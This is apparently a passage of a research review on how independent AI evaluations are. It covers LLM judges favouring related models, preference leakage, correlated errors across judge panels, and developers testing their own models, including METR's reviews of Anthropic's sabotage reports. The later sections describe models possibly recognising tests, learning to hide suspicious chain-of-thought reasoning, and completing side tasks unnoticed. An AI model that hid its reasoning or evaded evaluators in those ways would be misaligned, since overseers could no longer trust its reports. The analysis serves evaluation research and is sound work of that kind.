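Awuni and colleagues call the 61% figure descriptive, meaning it does not show that familiarity causes that share of family preference. Coefficients in this kind of model can shift when a variable is added, even if that variable has no causal effect. Some other property, possibly real quality, could also make text both easy to predict and highly rated. Settling the question would require an experiment that changes how predictable an answer is without changing how good it is.

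Pombal and colleagues found evidence that predictability doesn't fully explain judges' leniency, though only for judges grading their own answers, not those of related models. They grouped answers by how predictable the judge found them. If predictability explained everything, a judge would pass its own failures no more often than other models' failures in the same group. But in the most predictable group, judges were 1.48 times as likely to pass their own failures as other models' failures on programming tasks. On the medical test HealthBench the ratio was 1.03, so predictability may explain nearly all of the leniency there.

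### Checking against people and programs

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, checked family preference against human ratings. Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts. Three trained annotators rated each answer on qualities such as completeness and factual correctness, and the nine models rated the same answers. The researchers then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is:

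judge's score = judge's usual leniency + *β* × human score + own-answer bonus + family bonus + error

The family bonus is the extra score a judge gives to models from its own family, after adjusting for the judge's overall leniency and the human score for each answer. Without these adjustments, a judge could look biased because it scores all models generously or because its own family's answers are better. Claude and GPT judges gave this bonus, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

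The effects were small, but so were the differences between models. Most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and the 0.02 gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was about as large as the bonus that the biased judges gave their own answers. One weakness of this method is that when a judge notices something the annotators missed, the regression counts the resulting difference in scores as bias. The annotators' chance-corrected agreement was low, at 0.28, although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. Spiliopoulou and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with unrelated models in place of the annotators, and the Claude and GPT family bonuses remained.

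*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected 11,025 human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, including English and Yoruba, and compared twelve judges with them. In nine of twelve pairings between a judge and a related model, the judge favoured that model's answers more than the human preferences justified. This bias was clearest for overall quality and for how natural the text sounded. It is hard to tell from this data whether the bias also hides unsafe answers, because the annotators called 94.6% of the pairs a tie on safety.

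Vague criteria such as "natural" leave a lot of room for taste, so one might hope that strict yes-or-no criteria would remove the bias. Pombal and colleagues tested this using a ratio that is close to what matters for missed failures:

family ratio = rate at which a judge passes its relatives' failures ÷ rate at which it passes unrelated models' failures

A ratio of 1 means no family preference. A program determined what counted as a failure for simple instructions and programming tests, and a panel of five models did so for HealthBench.

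| Judge | Simple instructions | Programming tests | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.16 | 11.91 | 1.37 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.50 | 8.95 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.10 | 1.62 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.11 | 1.20 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

Strict criteria don't remove the bias. Most judges were more likely to pass a broken program from a related model than one from an unrelated model, even though they only had to decide whether the program would pass a given test. On simple instructions, the ratios comparing related with unrelated models are mostly close to 1, and many are too uncertain to distinguish from 1. On HealthBench, the Llama and Claude judges graded related models more harshly than other models.

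The two OpenAI figures for programming call for some caution because GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b are the only two models from their family in the study, and the family ratios lack the control for difficulty that Pombal and colleagues applied to self-preference.

A high ratio can also come from a small number of mistakes. GPT-5 got 97% of its programming verdicts right, the best of the twelve judges. Gemma 3 12B showed no favouritism, with a family ratio of 0.94, but got 26% of its verdicts wrong. A highly accurate judge that favours its own family may well let fewer faults through than an impartial judge that is often wrong.

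### Preference leakage

Preference leakage can affect a judge that has a different name and developer from the system it grades. Companies often train a model on another model's text because this is cheaper than paying people to write it. If the judge supplied that text, it may favor the trained model's answers because they share its habits. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named this problem and distinguished three relations that can cause it. The judge may be the same model that generated the data, one may descend from the other, or both may belong to the same family.

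For the main experiment, the researchers gave 30,000 prompts to three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They used each teacher's answers to train a separate copy of two student models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B. The students started from versions that had not been trained to follow instructions, so that they would not already have habits from another teacher. The students then competed in pairs on two sets of questions, with the teachers as judges.

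The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is judging:

excess = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate) ÷ average win rate

Each student's average is its mean win rate under the two students' teachers, and the leakage score is the mean of the two students' excesses. Suppose a student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the rival's teacher does. The 60% is 10 points above its 50% average, so its excess is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. A leakage score of 20% can therefore mean a 20-point gap between two judges grading the same answers.

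For the Mistral students, the score was 23.6% between GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% between Llama and Gemini. The Qwen students' scores were slightly higher, at 27.9% and 21.9%. Between GPT-4o and Llama, however, the scores were close to zero, at −0.1% for Mistral and 1.7% for Qwen. This could mean that neither teacher favors its own students, or that the two share the same preferences, in which case swapping one for the other as the judge would leave the bias in place. The score can't distinguish these explanations because it only measures how far two judges differ.

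Li and colleagues then varied the relation between judge and data generator, using the Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini lines.

| Relation of the judge to the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The data generator was itself the judge's student, same prompts | 19.3% |
| The data generator was itself the judge's student, new prompts | 22.3% |
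| Same family, closely related version | 8.9% |
| Same family, older generation | 2.8% |

In the two inheritance experiments, the judge's student wrote the training data for a new student. The judge favoured this "grandchild" almost as much as a direct student, and far more than students of a close sibling. In these experiments, the origin of the training data mattered more than the model family. The low score for older generations is encouraging, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are also weaker judges, and less consistent verdicts could have pulled the score towards zero.

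The score rose with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, and Li and colleagues found no threshold below which the effect disappeared. The score was much lower, at 5.2%, for students that learned from the teacher's choices between pairs of answers rather than from its writing.

Much of the preference seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score between GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. A small text classifier could identify which of three teachers had trained a student with 82.4% accuracy. Yet the judges could not recognise their own students' writing, with accuracy between 29.8% and 53.2%, so asking a judge whether it knows the author would not reveal the relation.

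Judges of image captions show a similar bias. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), twelve models that read both images and text captioned 4,500 pictures and scored one another's captions, producing about 1.3 million scores. The researchers adjusted for each judge's leniency and each captioner's quality. Four models built on Alibaba's Qwen tended to favour one another, with above-average scores in nine of the twelve pairings of judge and captioner among them. Not all four come from Alibaba; Molmo, for example, was made by the Allen Institute for AI.

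LLaVA-1.5 favoured two successors that reused parts of its training data and design. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other, although they come from different companies. Koyama and colleagues cannot say why, because developers do not disclose enough about their training data. The study covers only captions, so it does not show whether these models would overlook one another's errors on other tasks.

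### Where family preference mattered little

Family preference probably changed little on some recent benchmarks. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond safely to 500 prompts that involve risks to children. Claude Opus 4.6 carries 70% of the weight in the panel of three judges, and the two Claude models had the lowest failure rates, at 2.3% and 7.0%, so family preference is worth checking for. But GPT-5.4, which carries 25% of the weight, had the highest failure rate of the seven models, at 58.0%.

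Krishna-Kumar and colleagues chose the weights to match human verdicts, and on held-out cases the panel agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with one another. Favouritism is therefore unlikely to have produced a gap as large as the one between Claude and GPT-5.4. The panel's agreement with parents is weaker evidence about small differences, since parents disagreed with each other on 22% of the answers that two of them rated.

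*DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to people in crisis, checked for this bias more directly by removing the related judge from the panel for each of the eleven models that had one and scoring them again. Removing any judge shifts every score slightly, so the study first measured that shift on 14 models with no relative on the panel. After accounting for it, the study found that no model gained materially from having a relative as a judge. Llama 4 Maverick graded itself more harshly than the rest of the panel did. The result is more reassuring about the panel's scores than about the individual judges, because a panel dilutes each member's bias.

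*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judge explanations of how parts of a neural network work, and reports no consistent advantage for a judge's own family. That is right for the quality of descriptions, where the Gemini judge was about as generous to Claude and GPT as to itself. On accuracy, however, each judge scored its own family's explanations 5 or 6 points higher than the other judge scored the same explanations. GPT's explanations received 0.73 from the GPT judge and 0.67 from the Gemini judge, while Gemini's received 0.90 from the Gemini judge and 0.85 from the GPT judge. This difference is close to the lift that Awuni and colleagues measured. It was harmless for that study's purposes because the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

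Judges do not always prefer models similar to themselves. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) used a family-bias measure to compare models that write one word at a time with diffusion models, which refine a whole passage in steps. Two of the six judges preferred the type other than their own.

The evidence supports treating family preference as a common risk, but its size, and sometimes its direction, depends on the judge and the task. Only measurement can show whether it is present in a given evaluation.

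### What to change in practice

The easiest change is to choose a judge from a family that has no model in the comparison. If every good judge is related to one of the candidates, an evaluator can exclude the related judge when scoring each candidate and correct for the resulting shift in scores, as DistressBench did. Publishing each judge's scores separately takes almost no extra work and lets readers compare them for themselves.

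A panel from several families helps, but it doesn't replace a good judge. GPT-5's failed programs passed at 20 times the rate for unrelated models, and a panel of five families reduced that to about 4 times. Pombal and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of panels to including accurate judges rather than to mixing families. In the multilingual study by Mikhailov and colleagues, no panel matched human preferences better than the best single judge. Judges from different families can also share mistakes, which a majority vote does not correct.

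An evaluator who hides the source of an answer should hide indirect clues too. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific requests, removed model names from everything its three judges could see. It also withheld the cost per token, which can reveal the vendor.

The evaluator should also find out which models generated training data for the system under test, and treat those models as part of the system's family. This is harder than choosing a judge from another family because few developers publish the information, and an outside evaluator may have no way to get it. A developer testing its own system knows which models it used, and could at least disclose whether the judge, or a model derived from it, supplied any of the data. If the data's origin is unknown, choosing a judge from a different company does not establish that the judge is independent.

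The most useful change is to check a sample of verdicts against human judgments or a program's results. Mikhailov and colleagues paid annotators an average of $25 an hour, and each comparison took about 12 minutes, so 500 comparisons would cost roughly $2,500. Such a sample can reveal a bias and help correct it. Li and colleagues measured how much more often a judge wrongly favoured its student than the student's rival. Adjusting the judge's scores with a held-out set cut that difference from 17.8 to 7.3 points, while prompt instructions and paraphrasing did not help. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest subtracting the estimated family bonus from the scores.

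These corrections make a ranking fairer, but they don't reveal the faults the judge missed. If a related judge accepts an answer that fails to send a patient to hospital, taking two points off the model's total leaves that answer marked as safe. An evaluator looking for failures should therefore devote much of the human checking to answers the related judge passed, especially those an unrelated judge failed.

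## Different evaluators that make the same mistakes

An evaluator that has no stake in a system and is unrelated to it can still add very little if it misses the same faults as other evaluators. If a developer's testers and an outside evaluator both overlook a medical model's failure to send certain patients to hospital, readers get two reassuring reports about a model that still has the fault.

### The chance that both evaluators miss a fault

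How much a second evaluator adds depends on how often each one misses faults and on how far their misses overlap. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two miss rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses, then:

chance that both miss = *m*₁ × *m*₂ + *ρ* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to AI models that check the same claims. The product *m*₁ × *m*₂ is the overlap expected if the misses were unrelated, and the rest is extra overlap from correlated errors. If two evaluators each miss 20% of faults, the product is 4% and the square root is 16%.

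| Correlation between misses | Both miss | Share of one evaluator's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

A weaker evaluator can therefore be the better choice if its misses are independent of the system's. With an evaluator that independently misses 50% of faults, the system and evaluator both miss 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of faults, compared with 12% for an equally strong evaluator at a correlation of 0.5. The advantage disappears when the weaker evaluator's miss rate reaches 60%, because 0.2 × 0.6 is also 12%.

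The correlation between two evaluators' misses is easy to misread when their miss rates differ. If one evaluator misses 20% and the other 50%, the correlation cannot exceed 0.5, and at 0.5 the weaker evaluator misses everything the stronger one misses. If both miss 20%, each still catches 40% of the other's misses at the same correlation.

The formula assumes that someone investigates whenever either evaluator objects. If both must object before anyone acts, adding a second evaluator can only increase the number of missed faults. The formula also doesn't account for false alarms. A useless evaluator that objected to everything would have a miss rate of zero.

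### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI evaluators did. Some safety-critical systems, including the flap controls of the Airbus A310, ran two separately written programs and compared their outputs. The method relies on the programs rarely failing on the same input.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared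 the outputs with those of a trusted version.

Six programs never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were unrelated. On two tests, eight programs failed. Using programmers at separate universities did not prevent shared failures, since the preliminary analysis found that every common fault involved programs from both.

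Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically correct but not correct at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer missed one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the overlap partly to ambiguous specifications. But Knight and Leveson, who had revised the specification after problems in an earlier experiment, judged that none of the common faults came from ambiguity.

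They suggest instead that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. They also suggest that testing removes the one-off mistakes and leaves the shared ones. If that is right, outside evaluators of AI are likely to miss many of the remaining faults too, because they mostly look for faults that a developer's own tests did not catch.

Even so, a second program would have helped a great deal. The published counts imply that an average program failed on about 702 tests in a million, while an average pair failed together on about 13. Comparing a program with one other would therefore have exposed about 98% of its failures. If failures had been independent, the average pair would have failed together on less than one test in a million, so engineers who assumed independence would have badly overestimated the pair's reliability. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental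 Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

AI models that judge difficult cases err far more often than these programs did, and their errors overlap much more.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that several hundred models gave to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices would have matched 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although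 Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

These percentages count only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not joint miss rates. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates the two measures. Its joint failure rate is the chance that both models are wrong when at least one is, and its error agreement is the chance that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

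Shared errors matter most when one model marks another's work, because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer will mark it correct. Kim and colleagues used some of the models as judges and found that each one overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. The judges also understated the accuracy of stronger models, since a judge cannot give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself.

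A shared developer explained only part of the agreement. On the 71-model leaderboard, having the same developer raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by 2.2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by about 5.5 points. Two strong models from rival companies may therefore share more mistakes than a strong and a weak model from the same company.

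Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a score they call CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would give the same answer. Two models that each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, CAPA is 0.09 ÷ 0.18 = 0.5. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance. When probabilities are available, the full measure also uses the probability each model gave each option.

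Goel and colleagues tested whether similarity affects judging by giving 39 models 8,707 hard questions, once as multiple choice and once with free-text answers. They calculated similarity from the multiple-choice version and had nine judges mark the free-text answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy, with partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. Awuni and colleagues measured judges' preference for models from their own family, and this result extends that preference to models with no known relation to the judge.

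Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group that came from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions they used. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

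I would trust the direction of these results more than their size. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity* points out that CAPA assumes unrelated models would spread their wrong answers evenly over the options, but many questions have one especially tempting wrong answer. Answer keys also contain mistakes, so as models improve, a larger share of their supposed errors may come from questions where the key is wrong and the models are right to agree.

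Errors do not always overlap this much. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined four models' translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist texts. It found major errors in 150 passages. In 132 of those, only one model's translation had a major error, and in none did all four. But the study reviewed only translations that an automatic measure had flagged as unusual, so some errors that look unique may also appear in translations that nobody checked.

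### How many votes a panel is worth

If single judges are unreliable, an obvious remedy is to use several. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues made the early case for this in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). Across six datasets, their panel of smaller models from different families did better than a single large judge, at less than a seventh of the cost.

Correlated errors limit what a panel can gain. If *n* equally reliable judges have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, their average score is as precise as that of a smaller number of independent judges:

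effective number of judges = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Nine judges with a correlation of *ρ* = 0.5 count as 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8 independent judges. Adding more judges can never raise this number above 1 ÷ *ρ*, which is 2 here.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine judges from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the 1,000 items, the majority verdict of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine worth 2.18 independent votes. The figure was 2.35 and 2.48 on two similar datasets, and 1.99 on a test of preferences between pairs of answers.

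A majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, but would have been right on roughly 94% if their errors had been independent. The best single judge was right on 71.8%. On another dataset, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. This need not contradict Verga and colleagues, since a panel can beat one particular large judge without beating its own best member. But identifying the best member requires gold labels.

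Adding judges does not solve the problem. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) assembled a panel of 32 models for similar tasks and still found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes.

Kohli also estimates that panels of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, but the comparison favors people. Kohli simulated human panels by drawing labels at random from the 100 that people had given for each item, which leaves out any habits that a real group of annotators might share. The same people's majority verdict also defined the right answer. The estimate is therefore little evidence that human evaluators who trained together would avoid making the same mistakes.

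### When every judge is wrong

The effective number describes the precision of an average, not the chance that every judge misses the same fault, which is often what matters in safety testing. In Kohli's panel, the majority was wrong on 280 of the 1,000 items, but all nine judges gave the same wrong answer on only about 29. If people had checked the 681 items on which the judges disagreed, and decided correctly, only those roughly 29 errors would have remained. However, having people check that many items removes much of the reason for using models.

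For three or more evaluators, knowing each one's miss rate and every pairwise correlation is not enough to determine how often all of them miss the same fault. Suppose a system has four equally common kinds of fault, and three evaluators each miss two kinds. In one arrangement, all three miss the first kind and each misses a different one of the remaining kinds, so all three miss 25% of the faults. In another, all three catch the first kind and a different pair misses each of the remaining kinds, so at least one evaluator catches every fault. In both arrangements, each evaluator misses 50% of the faults and every pairwise correlation is zero.

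*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general result and tests it on 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models attempted 330 competition mathematics problems, and a program marked the answers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. That is about 2.5 times the 2.1% predicted by a statistical model that Chen fitted to the average pairwise correlation.

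Seventeen problems is a small sample, and the margin of error runs from 1.7 to 3.4 times. Every model would also fail a problem whose answer key was wrong, so some of the 17 may not be the models' mistakes. The models were also solving problems, not judging answers. Still, an evaluator who relied on pairwise correlations would probably have been too optimistic about a large panel.

When there are no gold labels, agreement between judges is a tempting substitute for the truth. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a correction that pulls each judge's ratings towards the consensus of all the judges. It reduced disagreement between judges by up to 63.4% and raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. The correction helps against one judge's peculiar tastes, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may reinforce a bias that most of the judges share.

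### What makes errors differ

Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different model families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.603. The two same-family pairs had correlations of about 0.44, while pairs from different families averaged 0.389. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of judges from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges tended to err on the same items. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the families on a panel can change which candidate wins, but this does not necessarily make the verdict more accurate.

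Gorbett and colleagues directly measured the joint miss rate, which is how often two models both accept the same false statement. They had 15 open models from five families judge whether statements were true, and trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal states, to make the same judgements. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint misses fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, joint misses rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

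The formula explains why the gain was so small. Correlation accounted for only about half of the joint misses, so reducing it by about a quarter removed about one percentage point. Improving accuracy had a larger effect, and looking inside a model can do that without making the evaluator more independent. When Gorbett and colleagues replaced the models' own verdicts with those of the first kind of probe, joint misses fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. Almost all of the improvement came from lower individual miss rates, and the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the verdicts they replaced.

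Using an evaluator that works differently can reduce shared errors more than using one from a different company. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared generative language models with RoBERTa, an older kind of model that sorts text into categories. On one labelling task, pairs of generative models shared an average of 52% of their errors, compared with about 13% expected if their errors were unrelated. In two of the study's three tasks, the generative models' errors overlapped with one another about 2.2 times as much as with RoBERTa's. The study suggests that generative models draw similar boundaries between categories because developers train them on similar data with similar procedures.

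Changing the instructions is much less effective. When Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels and raised the temperature, the effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Perhaps judges that reason in similar ways are more likely to reach the same wrong conclusion.

A panel can also improve when less accurate judges replace some of its more accurate ones. Li, Yu and Li took panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members, ranked between first and sixth for accuracy, with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. The new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, and their effective size, measured by how varied the judges' errors were, rose by 25% to 56%. The gain in accuracy is small, and finding the right replacements requires gold labels.

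Formal checks, such as running a piece of code, change the method of evaluation more thoroughly. They can still miss a fault if nobody wrote a test for it, or if the person who wrote the test misunderstood the task in the same way the model did.

Some formal checks work without a known right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models accept both statements, they must have made the same error, and a program can detect this without knowing arithmetic. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors in the models' own verdicts, depending on the dataset. It cannot catch two models that both accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. A model that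 has learned to be consistent may therefore pass the check more often without being more accurate.

Human expertise should help most where models lack relevant experience. A doctor who has seen a rare emergency may recognise its symptoms even when every model classifies them as minor. But experts with the same training may also miss the same things.

### Several organisations with one blind spot

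The same reasoning applies to organisations that test AI, though nobody appears to have measured how often they miss the same faults. Working separately may not prevent this. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programmers worked separately, at universities on opposite sides of the United States, and still made the same mistakes. Evaluation organisations will also tend to look in the same places if they use the same public benchmarks and the same LLM judge, hire from the same few laboratories and start from the developer's own description of the risks.

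Comparing findings may even give two organisations false confidence. Suppose a system has 100 faults and each organisation finds 80 of them. If their misses are unrelated, 64 faults will appear on both lists. A standard method estimates the total by multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by the overlap, and 80 × 80 ÷ 64 gives the correct answer of 100. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the lists will share 72 faults and the estimate falls to about 89. Together the organisations have found 88, so they would conclude that about one fault remains when there are 12.

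Gorbett and colleagues ran into a similar problem with a more elaborate method that estimates error rates from agreement. On film reviews, it underestimated the rate of joint misses for most pairs of models.

A developer could get a better measure by training several known faults into a copy of a model, giving the copy to each organisation and recording which faults each one finds. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and organisations that know about the exercise may search harder than usual. But the developer would at least learn which organisations miss the same faults. A company that plans to embed several evaluators could use the results to choose one that catches what the others miss, even if that evaluator finds fewer faults overall.

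## Developers assessing their own models

When a company tests its own model, its staff decide which dangers to consider, how hard to test for them, which scores count as worrying and which runs to report. Even an honest team can miss a fault at any of these points. Anthropic provides the best-documented examples, because it publishes long reports on its models' risks and METR has reviewed several of those reports in detail.

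### Choosing what to test and how hard

Nobody can test for everything, so a developer starts from a list of dangers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three: models that act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report, points out that the list is not exhaustive. A medical model's failure to send certain patients to hospital fits none of the three, so a team working through this list would not look for it.

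A developer can also identify a danger but assess only part of it. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that the risk from automated research was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objected that the danger could also arise without full automation. If a model did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction of research, AI progress could speed up enormously, and a team checking only for full automation would miss this.

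Test results also depend on the developer's effort, because a model that fails a task at the first attempt may manage it with better tools, more attempts or extra training. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) suggests that a very expensive setup, such as voting over 1,000 attempts, might have made the same model reliable on hour-long software tasks. METR did not think this made Opus 4 dangerous, since such setups are costly and impractical, but it implies that the limit Anthropic measured depended partly on how much Anthropic spent.

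Effort matters most for rare behaviour. If a fault appears in a fraction *p* of runs, then:

chance that *n* runs show it at least once = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Anthropic described some of its tests of Opus 4.6 as small-sample investigations. These tests used honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. A clean result from a small sample can rule out common misbehaviour but can easily miss rare faults. If a fault appears once in 1,000 runs, 100 runs have about a 10% chance of showing it, and about 3,000 runs are needed for a 95% chance. A model in wide use will soon produce such a fault.

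### Deciding what counts and what to report

A developer assessing its own model has to judge which results are worrying. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, notes that Anthropic never said, even roughly, how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would point to dangerous goals. Without such a standard, a team can explain each bad transcript as a minor lapse and never conclude that the lapses add up to a serious problem.

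A developer that does set a threshold can also change it. Anthropic's August 2026 report lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. These changes may be justified, since a threshold written for weaker models can turn out to be vague or irrelevant. But readers can't easily tell whether a new threshold is better or just more convenient for the developer. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains more broadly that, under the policy behind these reports, the company promises to make a good argument for safety and also decides what counts as one.

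The clearest measurements of selective reporting come from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that an undisclosed policy let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and submit only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for equal models.

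Some of that gain can be legitimate, because a company that tries ten versions may find one that is better. The researchers therefore also entered private versions of their own on the real Arena, and found that multiple submissions could bring an advantage by luck even when the underlying models were identical. If the scores of ten identical models vary randomly in a bell curve, the highest will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above their true level. A company that reports only the highest score is reporting a real result, but it omits the nine other scores needed to put that result in context.

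These findings describe the Arena in early 2025, and the Arena ranks models by user preference, not safety. But the same arithmetic applies to safety tests. A team that tries ten versions of a safeguard on the same test and reports the lowest failure rate will understate how often the safeguard fails, unless it retests the chosen version on new cases.

### METR's readings of Anthropic's reports

METR's first review, in October 2025, covered Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR agreed after reading an unredacted version and asking for further evidence. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. Because Anthropic then revised its report, the final review listed 9 minor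 and 3 significant issues, some of them new.

One of those revisions corrected a factual error. Testers read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out, which makes the text less useful as evidence. Anthropic first told METR that Opus 4's training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and changed parts of the report. METR had also planned to interview employees who had not seen the company's official answers. By publication, it had managed only one interview, in which it found no substantial inconsistencies.

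In March 2026 METR reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its two main objections were that Opus 4.6 might have recognised Anthropic's artificial scenarios as tests, and that the main evidence for a limit on its abilities was a small survey of Anthropic's employees. METR also pointed to misbehaviour, none of it severe, that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught. It therefore marked itself "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from such an assessment.

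Anthropic told METR in private correspondence that its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to deceive, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had errors nobody had caught.

Anthropic and its outside reviewer both reached their verdicts without knowing about a January break-in, discovered by Anthropic in August, that involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The break-in was relevant evidence about the model's behaviour, though it does not show that the risk of catastrophe was higher than "very low".

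METR's third review, in May 2026, dealt with automated research and looked closely at the staff survey. Opus 4.6 had scored too high on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work for them to show what it could not do, so Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the survey would have recorded a unanimous no even if all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%.

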